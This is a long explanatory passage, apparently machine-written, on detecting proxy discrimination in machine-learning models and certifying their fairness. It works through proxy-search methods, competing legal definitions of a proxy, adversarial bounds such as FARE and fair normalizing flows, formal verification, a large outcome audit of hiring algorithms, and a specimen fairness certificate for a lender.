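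Even a proxy as obvious as relationship status can have a modest overall association with sex. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, found that the dataset lists 19,715 men and one woman as husbands, and 2,328 women and three men as wives. But relationship status as a whole scored 0.271 for association with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1, because values such as "own child" reveal much less. An auditor who applied a threshold of 0.3 to whole columns would have missed this proxy.

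In two smaller cases, parts of the program were more strongly associated with race or gender than its final decision was. The promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a lawsuit over exams for firefighters in New Haven, had an association of 0.044 with race, but its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. A model of Japanese credit decisions had an association of 0.005 with gender, but its first test, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. A lender could defend that test as relevant to repayment. With only 118 firefighters and 125 credit applicants, these examples illustrate the method but provide little evidence of how reliable it is.

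### Five weak cues and a 75% threshold

Suppose an auditor flags any calculation that identifies the group correctly more than 75% of the time. If the two groups are the same size and errors are equally common in both, this threshold corresponds to an association of about 0.10. A model receives five independent cues, each present in two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B.

| Cues combined | Number of combinations | Best guess at the group is right | Above 75%? |
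|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 66.7% | No |
| 2 | 10 | 66.7% | No |
| 3 | 10 | 74.1% | No |
| 4 | 5 | 74.1% | No |
| 5 | 1 | 79.0% | Yes |

All 30 smaller combinations pass, but the full set fails. The 13% of group A who show every cue can be identified as members with 97% certainty, as in the earlier calculation with five cues.

The procedure can catch cues that the program simply adds together, because it treats a sum as one expression and considers its terms in any order. It can miss cues that act in different places. For example, one cue might change the weight on income while another changes the penalty for a missed payment. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not detect many different expressions that are each weakly influential but have a strong influence together. The final decision may still be associated with the group, unless other parts of the model offset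 the effect, as in the disguised bank example.

A probe trained on all five cues would reach 79% without trying each combination. But, like any probe, it would not show whether the model combines the cues and acts on the result. Checking every combination of n units means checking 2ⁿ − 1 of them, even ignoring the different weights each combination could use. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than 10⁹⁰. A single layer of a language model can have thousands of units.

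### Searching without listing every combination

For linear regression, an optimiser can replace the list. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, start from a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ and consider every component of the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1.

A component can include all, part or none of each input's contribution. Its association is the square of its correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of Ŷ. The optimiser searches for the most influential component whose association exceeds the threshold. An approximate version solves the problem efficiently and never misses a proxy. However, it can flag components that are not proxies because it overestimates influence, typically by a factor of three to four in one experiment.

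Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. A search for proxies in the model took less than a second and found a combination of 58 inputs with an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial make-up, compared with 0.73 for the best single input. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions, because other inputs cancelled most of its effect. Exempting any one input made little difference, since the rest still formed proxies almost as strong.

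They found much weaker proxies in an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. When they treated gang membership as a justified input, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. Exempting gang membership depends on a human judgement and on whether police record it even-handedly.

Datta and colleagues left deep networks to future work because writing one out in their programming language would produce an enormous program. The method for linear regression could in principle search thousands of units at once in a network's final layer, where the score for "approve" is usually a weighted sum of the units. But it would miss nonlinear calculations in earlier layers, including the one in the example above, where two units reveal the group only when multiplied. Nguyen and Tan's subspace search also avoids listing combinations,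 but it looks for whatever reproduces the effect of changing a name and doesn't test separately for association.

### One degree and several definitions

Even a complete search would leave open whether its thresholds capture the right idea of a proxy. Take a company that screens applicants for programming jobs by whether they have a computer science degree. Half the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the degree. The company trains a model on past performance ratings, which could have come about in two ways:

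| Share with good ratings | Ratings reflect skill | Ratings reflect sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the degree | 70% | 80% |
| Men without it | 40% | 80% |
| Women with the degree | 70% | 30% |
| Women without it | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone with the degree | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone without it | 40% | 40% |

A model that receives only the degree learns the same thing in both cases. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts everyone with the degree and nobody else. The degree has an association of 0.16 with sex and an influence of 0.5 in both cases, so the definition from Datta and colleagues gives the same result.

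The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) would distinguish the cases. According to Hellman, they count a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected attribute. If ratings reflect skill, the degree still predicts them among people of the same sex, so it is not a proxy. It is a proxy if ratings reflect sex, because it then does not predict them among men or among women. Hellman objects that this account would not count many postcodes as proxies, because their link to wealth makes them useful predictors apart from their correlation with the protected attribute.

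Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute influences and that people choose to label a proxy. If people accept that influence as non-discriminatory, they can label the variable a resolving variable instead. At Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate once analysts accounted for department. Anyone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable can use it to explain the overall gap. People could classify choice of degree as either a proxy or a resolving variable.

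Once someone has labelled the degree a proxy, the test is whether giving or removing it would change the distribution of predictions:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Here P is the proxy, and "do" means setting its value and letting the consequences follow. Suppose the degree adds two years of programming experience, and a model awards three points per year of experience but gives the degree itself no weight. Giving someone the degree would still raise their score by six points, so the model fails the causal test. To pass, it has to subtract six points for the degree. The procedure from Datta and colleagues could then flag the deduction, because it is associated with sex and affects the score. If the procedure replaced the deduction with a constant, the model would fail the causal test again.

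The causal account also leaves out some apparent proxies. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that wants to avoid applicants with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health affects both healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts, but neither causes the other, so the causal account would not count this willingness as a proxy.

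### Legal and historical accounts

Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for direct discrimination in EU law. Proxy capacity requires an "inextricable link" between a criterion and a protected characteristic, such as the link between pregnancy and sex. Proxy use requires the criterion to have contributed significantly to someone's less favourable treatment. If a criterion meets both tests, the decision-maker generally cannot defend the decision as justified.

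Courts have not clearly defined which links count as inextricable. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose out, so the rule was directly discriminatory. The EU's Court of Justice went further and treated a ban on large religious or political symbols at work as potentially direct discrimination, even though it could also affect people who wear such symbols for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts seem to require a deterministic link, not just a correlation. The computer science degree would probably not meet that standard, although the company might still have to justify using it under the rules on indirect discrimination.

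Two criteria that look harmless separately can together be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being above a certain age establishes someone's sex, but together the two criteria can identify only men. It is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept as such a link. Weerts and colleagues also warn against treating their tests as a certification of non-discrimination, because a model can pass them and still discriminate directly in another way.

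US constitutional law focuses on intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for government jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court said the law would count as sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen the preference because it disadvantaged women. Hellman points out that, by that standard, machine-learning systems would almost never use proxies unless someone deliberately set them up to do so.

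The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whose article *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) Hellman discusses, instead counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. A feature could therefore be a proxy even if its current measured correlation with the protected attribute were zero.

| Account | Is the degree a proxy if ratings reflect skill? | Is it a proxy if they reflect sex? |
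|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Yes, if above both thresholds | Yes, if above both thresholds |
| Prince and Schwarcz | No | Yes |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Depends on how people label it | Depends on how people label it |
| Direct discrimination in EU law | Probably not | Probably not |
| Intention | Only if chosen to exclude women | Only if chosen to exclude women |
| Johnson | Yes, if discrimination kept women out of the field | Yes, if discrimination produced the ratings |

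### What activations leave undecided

The two versions of the hiring model have the same weights and produce the same activations for every applicant. An auditor could examine both completely and still not know whether the degree is a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's account. That depends on how ratings vary among men and among women, information the model never received.

More data would settle that question but not every causal question. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that knowing the full joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the true outcome and the predictions is generally not enough to determine whether a model discriminates in their causal sense, because different causal processes can produce the same distribution. Recording the activations does not help, because the network calculates them from the features. Activations also cannot show why an employer chose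 a criterion or why few women took a particular degree.

The choice among the accounts is also partly moral. Hellman argues that calling a feature a proxy means we should treat decisions based on it like decisions based on the protected attribute. That judgment depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman holds that decisions based on race or sex are especially likely to demean people, so a feature is a proxy if using it has a similar meaning.

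Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination requires someone to treat the protected attribute as a reason for a decision, or whether it is enough for the attribute to cause the decision. If researchers found that a network calculates an applicant's race and lowers the score as a result, that would be strong evidence of a cause, but Hellman leaves open whether any process in a machine is enough like acting for a reason.

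## What a certificate could truthfully state

An auditor can try to certify a number without settling what counts as a proxy. One candidate is the largest gap in approval rates between groups that any decision rule based on a given representation could produce.

### The best possible adversary

Suppose someone tries to guess people's group from their representations. Researchers call such a guesser an adversary. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two groups, so random guessing scores 50%:

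BA(h) = ½ [P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1)].

Any decision rule can double as an adversary. Take a lender that approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. Guessing "group 1" for everyone it approves and "group 0" for everyone it rejects is right for 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a balanced accuracy of 55%. In general, a rule with an approval gap of Δ yields an adversary with a balanced accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. The best possible adversary, h*, must do at least as well, so every decision rule satisfies

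Δ ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) traces this inequality to papers published between 2015 and 2018. The inequality extends the earlier limit from readers that use a cut-off to all readers. If the best possible adversary scores 52%, no decision rule can have a gap of more than 4 points, even one designed to discriminate.

But an auditor has only a trained probe, whose accuracy is a lower limit on what the best possible adversary, h*, could achieve. A probe that scores 52% therefore proves that some decision rule would have a gap of at least 4 points, but it doesn't rule out another rule with a gap of 40. In the earlier example of two units that agree in one group and disagree in the other, a linear probe scores 50% even though the best adversary scores 100%.

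In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) showed that a failed probe can mislead. They applied three methods that train an encoder to defeat an adversary to the Adult census data, then attacked the resulting encodings with different adversaries. The new attacks were simple. One used a larger network, and the others added a preprocessing step.

| Method | Attribute recovered by the kind of adversary used in training | Attribute recovered by a different adversary | Proven maximum |
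|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair normalizing flows | not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

An auditor who ran only the first test on MaxEnt-ARL would have reported perfect erasure. If the two groups count equally, the second test implies that some decision rule would produce approval rates about 70 percentage points apart.

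### Calculating the best adversary with fair normalizing flows

Fair normalizing flows, which Parikh and colleagues used in their experiments on alignment, make it possible to calculate the best adversary instead of searching for it. The last row of the table therefore has a proven maximum.

1. Estimate how common each combination of inputs is within each group. This gives two probability densities, p₀ and p₁.
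2. Train a separate encoder for each group, f₀ and f₁, so that the two groups' representations overlap as much as possible. Both encoders are invertible, which means that each representation comes from exactly one input in each group.
3. For any representation z, run the encoders backwards to find those two inputs, and calculate how likely z is in each group:

 log p(z | A = a) = log pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂fₐ⁻¹/∂z|.

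The last term corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around z. No adversary can do better than guessing the group in which z is more likely. The certifier runs this rule on samples from both groups and adds a margin for sampling error.

By Balunović and colleagues' formula, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires data from about 87,000 people in each group, and a margin of five points requires about 3,500.

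A proven maximum of 61.1% still allows an approval gap of 22 points. Actual classifiers can have much smaller gaps than the bound allows. On a set of health insurance records, the method cut one classifier's gap from 39 points to 8, and accuracy fell by 3.9%.

The guarantee depends on the densities estimated in the first step. If both estimates are slightly wrong, the true gap can exceed the certified one by the sum of the two errors, and Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that these errors often can't be calculated exactly. They checked their bounds by training adversaries on the real data, and the bounds held. This is encouraging, but it is the same kind of evidence as a failed probe. Choosing between the encoders f₀ and f₁ also requires each person's group, so a lender would have to collect the attribute that it must withhold under fairness through unawareness.

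### Counting people in cells

FARE, the method from Jovanović and colleagues, avoids estimating densities by limiting the number of possible representations. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. For each cell, the best adversary guesses the group with the larger share of its members there, and its balanced accuracy is half the sum of those shares. Here is an invented example with three cells.

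| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 110% |

The best adversary scores 55%, so the largest possible gap is 10 points. A lender would reach that gap by approving everyone in cell 1 and nobody else. The same limit applies to a neural network of any size, because its only input is the cell.

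In practice, the shares are estimated from a sample, so FARE replaces each estimate with a cautious upper limit. It calculates one set of limits for the overall sizes of the groups, another for the mix of groups in each cell, and a third for the sum over cells. The chance that any of these limits is wrong is at most 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the data and whatever type of model is later trained on the cells, provided that the people in the sample are a random draw from the population the certificate covers.

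On the health insurance data, with age as the protected attribute, one classifier trained on FARE's representations had a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified maximum of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1. When they reused representations for five new prediction tasks, the certified maximum ranged from 12 to 73 points, and a maximum of 73 is valid but nearly useless.

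Using fewer cells usually tightens the certificate but discards information. With only six cells, a classifier for US incomes had a gap of half a point between men and women, but its accuracy was 75.1%, which the researchers considered a large sacrifice.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises FARE's certificates as loose, often several times larger than the gap a user wants. Its alternative method lets the user choose the maximum gap and the confidence level in advance. The method trains an encoder and an adversary on one part of the data, then tests the adversary on people held out from training. If the upper confidence limit on the gap is too high, it returns "no solution found". It does not try another encoder on the same held-out people, because repeated attempts would eventually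 produce a pass by luck. An organisation that kept revising a model until it passed its audit could also end up with a pass by luck.

In 20 runs on each of three datasets, the method kept the gap below the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. But the proof assumes the test uses the best possible adversary, and Luo and colleagues use a trained one. The method controls sampling error but not the error from using a weaker adversary than the proof assumes.

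### Why these methods have not reached language models

All three methods were built for and tested on tables with named columns. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for a large language model. Estimating a density over all possible résumés is far harder than estimating one over a few columns, and sorting résumés into a few dozen cells would discard most of what makes a language model useful.

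The adversary bound also applies only to decisions computed from the certified representation alone. If an auditor certifies the last token's representation at layer 10, attention heads in later layers can still copy the applicant's group from other positions. For a one-word answer, the auditor can safely certify the last token's representation at the final layer, because the answer depends on nothing else.

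At that point, though, a lender interested in one decision could compare approval rates. That takes less data, and the result applies to the actual rule instead of the worst imaginable one. Certifying a representation is worthwhile mainly when many people will use it for decisions that nobody has specified yet.

### Proving that one input makes no difference

Formal verification proves a property mathematically instead of testing it on samples. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) aims to prove that any two possible people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. The proof has to cover every combination of inputs within the permitted ranges, including combinations that appear in no dataset.

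Fairify gives a solver two copies of the network and uses it to search for a pair of inputs that violates the fairness condition. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network passes. Each hidden neuron can be active or inactive, so a network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns to consider. Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the inputs into regions and, for each region, removing the neurons that stay inactive throughout it.

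Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Without these simplifications, the solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within half an hour each and found a violation in every one. The results for separate regions were more informative. In one credit model with 24 neurons, Fairify certified 199 of 201 regions and found violations in the other two, so a developer would know where to look.

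Later work can produce networks that pass. The classifiers in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) are provably fair before training begins, and the trained versions come with proofs covering the whole input space.

However, the property is narrow, because a model only has to pass the counterfactual test. The postcode lender passed that test despite an 80-point gap, so it would receive a certificate.

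*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) extends the method to other fairness measures by calculating how much of the input space leads to each decision, but it also only covers classification tasks with explicit input labels. A résumé has no such label, so someone has to decide which words to change, and a proof about "he" and "she" doesn't cover mentions of a netball team or a women's college.

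Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, applied formal proofs to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They turned census records into sentences and trained the word vectors so that gendered words such as "male" and "female" lay very close together. For each sentence, they calculated how far the word vectors could move while the predicted income category provably stayed the same. The sentence passed if all the gendered alternatives lay within that distance.

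A network with 8 transformer blocks passed verification on 45 of 50 sentences. One with 10 blocks was equally accurate but passed on only 6. The method cannot distinguish an unfair network from one that is too complicated to verify, so Chen and colleagues count both as failures. They left out even BERT because verifying it was impractical. The successful proofs depend heavily on the training of the word vectors, which had already made "male" and "female" almost indistinguishable to the network, so they are close to a proof of fairness through unawareness for a list of words.

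For a large model, random sampling is more realistic. *Lumos* (2025) is a system for writing such tests as short programs. One example program builds random prompts, asks a model to complete a sentence for a male engineer and for a female engineer, and has a judge compare the answers. It repeats this 1,000 times and calculates a confidence interval. If none of the 1,000 pairs showed bias, the true rate of bias would be below 0.37% with 95% confidence, provided the judge is reliable. That figure would apply only to prompts drawn in the same way and would not describe the model's internals.

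### What four million job applications revealed

Outcome audits examine decisions that a system has actually made. The largest one for hiring algorithms, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. It shows that such an audit can find a lot but can also easily miss it. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play short computer games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Its models then recommended some applicants to the employer. The models received no names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

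The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, as do the ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, they found that the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions were often popular and received 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. At equal recommendation rates, about 41,000 more of these applications would have gone forward.

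Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the discrepancy with a vendor that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers and equally many applicants of each race for each job, it could look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
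|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, but the combined figures show no disparity. An internal certificate that covers "hiring" in general could hide the same kind of failure.

The reported figures are probably too low. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. Bommasani and colleagues also adjusted for the number of positions they tested. Without that adjustment, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

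A small audit that finds no significant difference has the same weakness as a failed probe. Suppose a position has 30 Black and 30 White applicants, and the model recommends half of each group. The true gap could still be as large as 25 points in either direction. A certificate therefore has to report the upper confidence limit on the gap, not the absence of a significant difference.

Past decisions also cannot show how a model will treat a new job, a new group or a differently worded application. An auditor with access to the model can learn more by running it on cases that never arose. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models and found that even the least successful applicant would have received a recommendation from 52 of them. In the actual decisions, 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation, which is more than chance would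 predict. Checking each position's selection rates would not have revealed that pattern. The audit could not test equalized odds, because the records do not show who would have done the job well.

### What the law asks for

Current rules mostly concern outcomes. Under Title VII in the United States, a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, and the four-fifths rule comes from this doctrine of disparate impact. A 2025 executive order put the doctrine under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's eventual effect was unclear. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for independent bias audits of hiring tools, but the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers and doesn't address how combined results differ from those for a single position. Employers also have discretion over whether the law applies to them, which has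 limited its effect.

California's regulators have clarified that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions, and in July 2026 legislators were considering further testing and transparency duties, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk by default, and under its original timetable the related duties for providers and employers were to start on 2 August 2026. Neither Bommasani and colleagues nor PYMNTS describes any rule that accepts evidence from a model's internals in place of evidence about its decisions. Evidence from internals might still support an employer's risk assessment or help an applicant show that a model relied on race.

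### A specimen certificate

After applying LEACE, which equalizes group averages, a developer could truthfully state that no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, at one layer and for the people whose data was used to fit the edit. To make a statement about decisions, the developer would need an upper bound on how differently any decision rule could treat the groups.

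Imagine a lender whose language model reads loan applications. An encoder sorts the final layer's representation at the last token into one of ten cells, and the program that approves or rejects people receives only the cell. The lender tests this on 10,000 Black and 10,000 White applicants whose data played no part in building the encoder. In this sample, the most unfair possible rule would have a gap of 3 points. For k cells and n people per group, a standard allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is

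√(k/n) + √(ln 20 / n) = 0.032 + 0.017 = 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The certified maximum is therefore 7.9 points, which the lender rounds up to 8.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Race as reported by applicants, Black or White |
| Layer | Final layer, last token, sorted into ten cells by an encoder fixed before the test |
| Reader class | Any decision rule that receives the cell and no other information about the applicant |
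| Population | People who applied for a personal loan on the lender's standard form between January and June 2026 |
| Fairness measure | Demographic parity, as the difference in approval rates |
| Bound | At most 8 percentage points |
| Confidence | 95%, from one test on a random sample of 10,000 people per group |
| Not covered | Error rates among people who would repay, other groups, other forms or prompts, and proxy use, which depends on the definition and thresholds chosen |

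The dates matter because a change in base rates can break demographic parity, as Parikh and colleagues showed. A lender still using the model in 2027 would need a new sample.

Even a valid certificate of this kind would not guarantee that the lender passes the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 50% and 42% differ by 8 points and give a ratio of 0.84, but rates of 20% and 12% differ by the same amount and give a ratio of 0.60. A gap of at most 8 points guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only if the lender approves 40% or more of the group with the higher rate.
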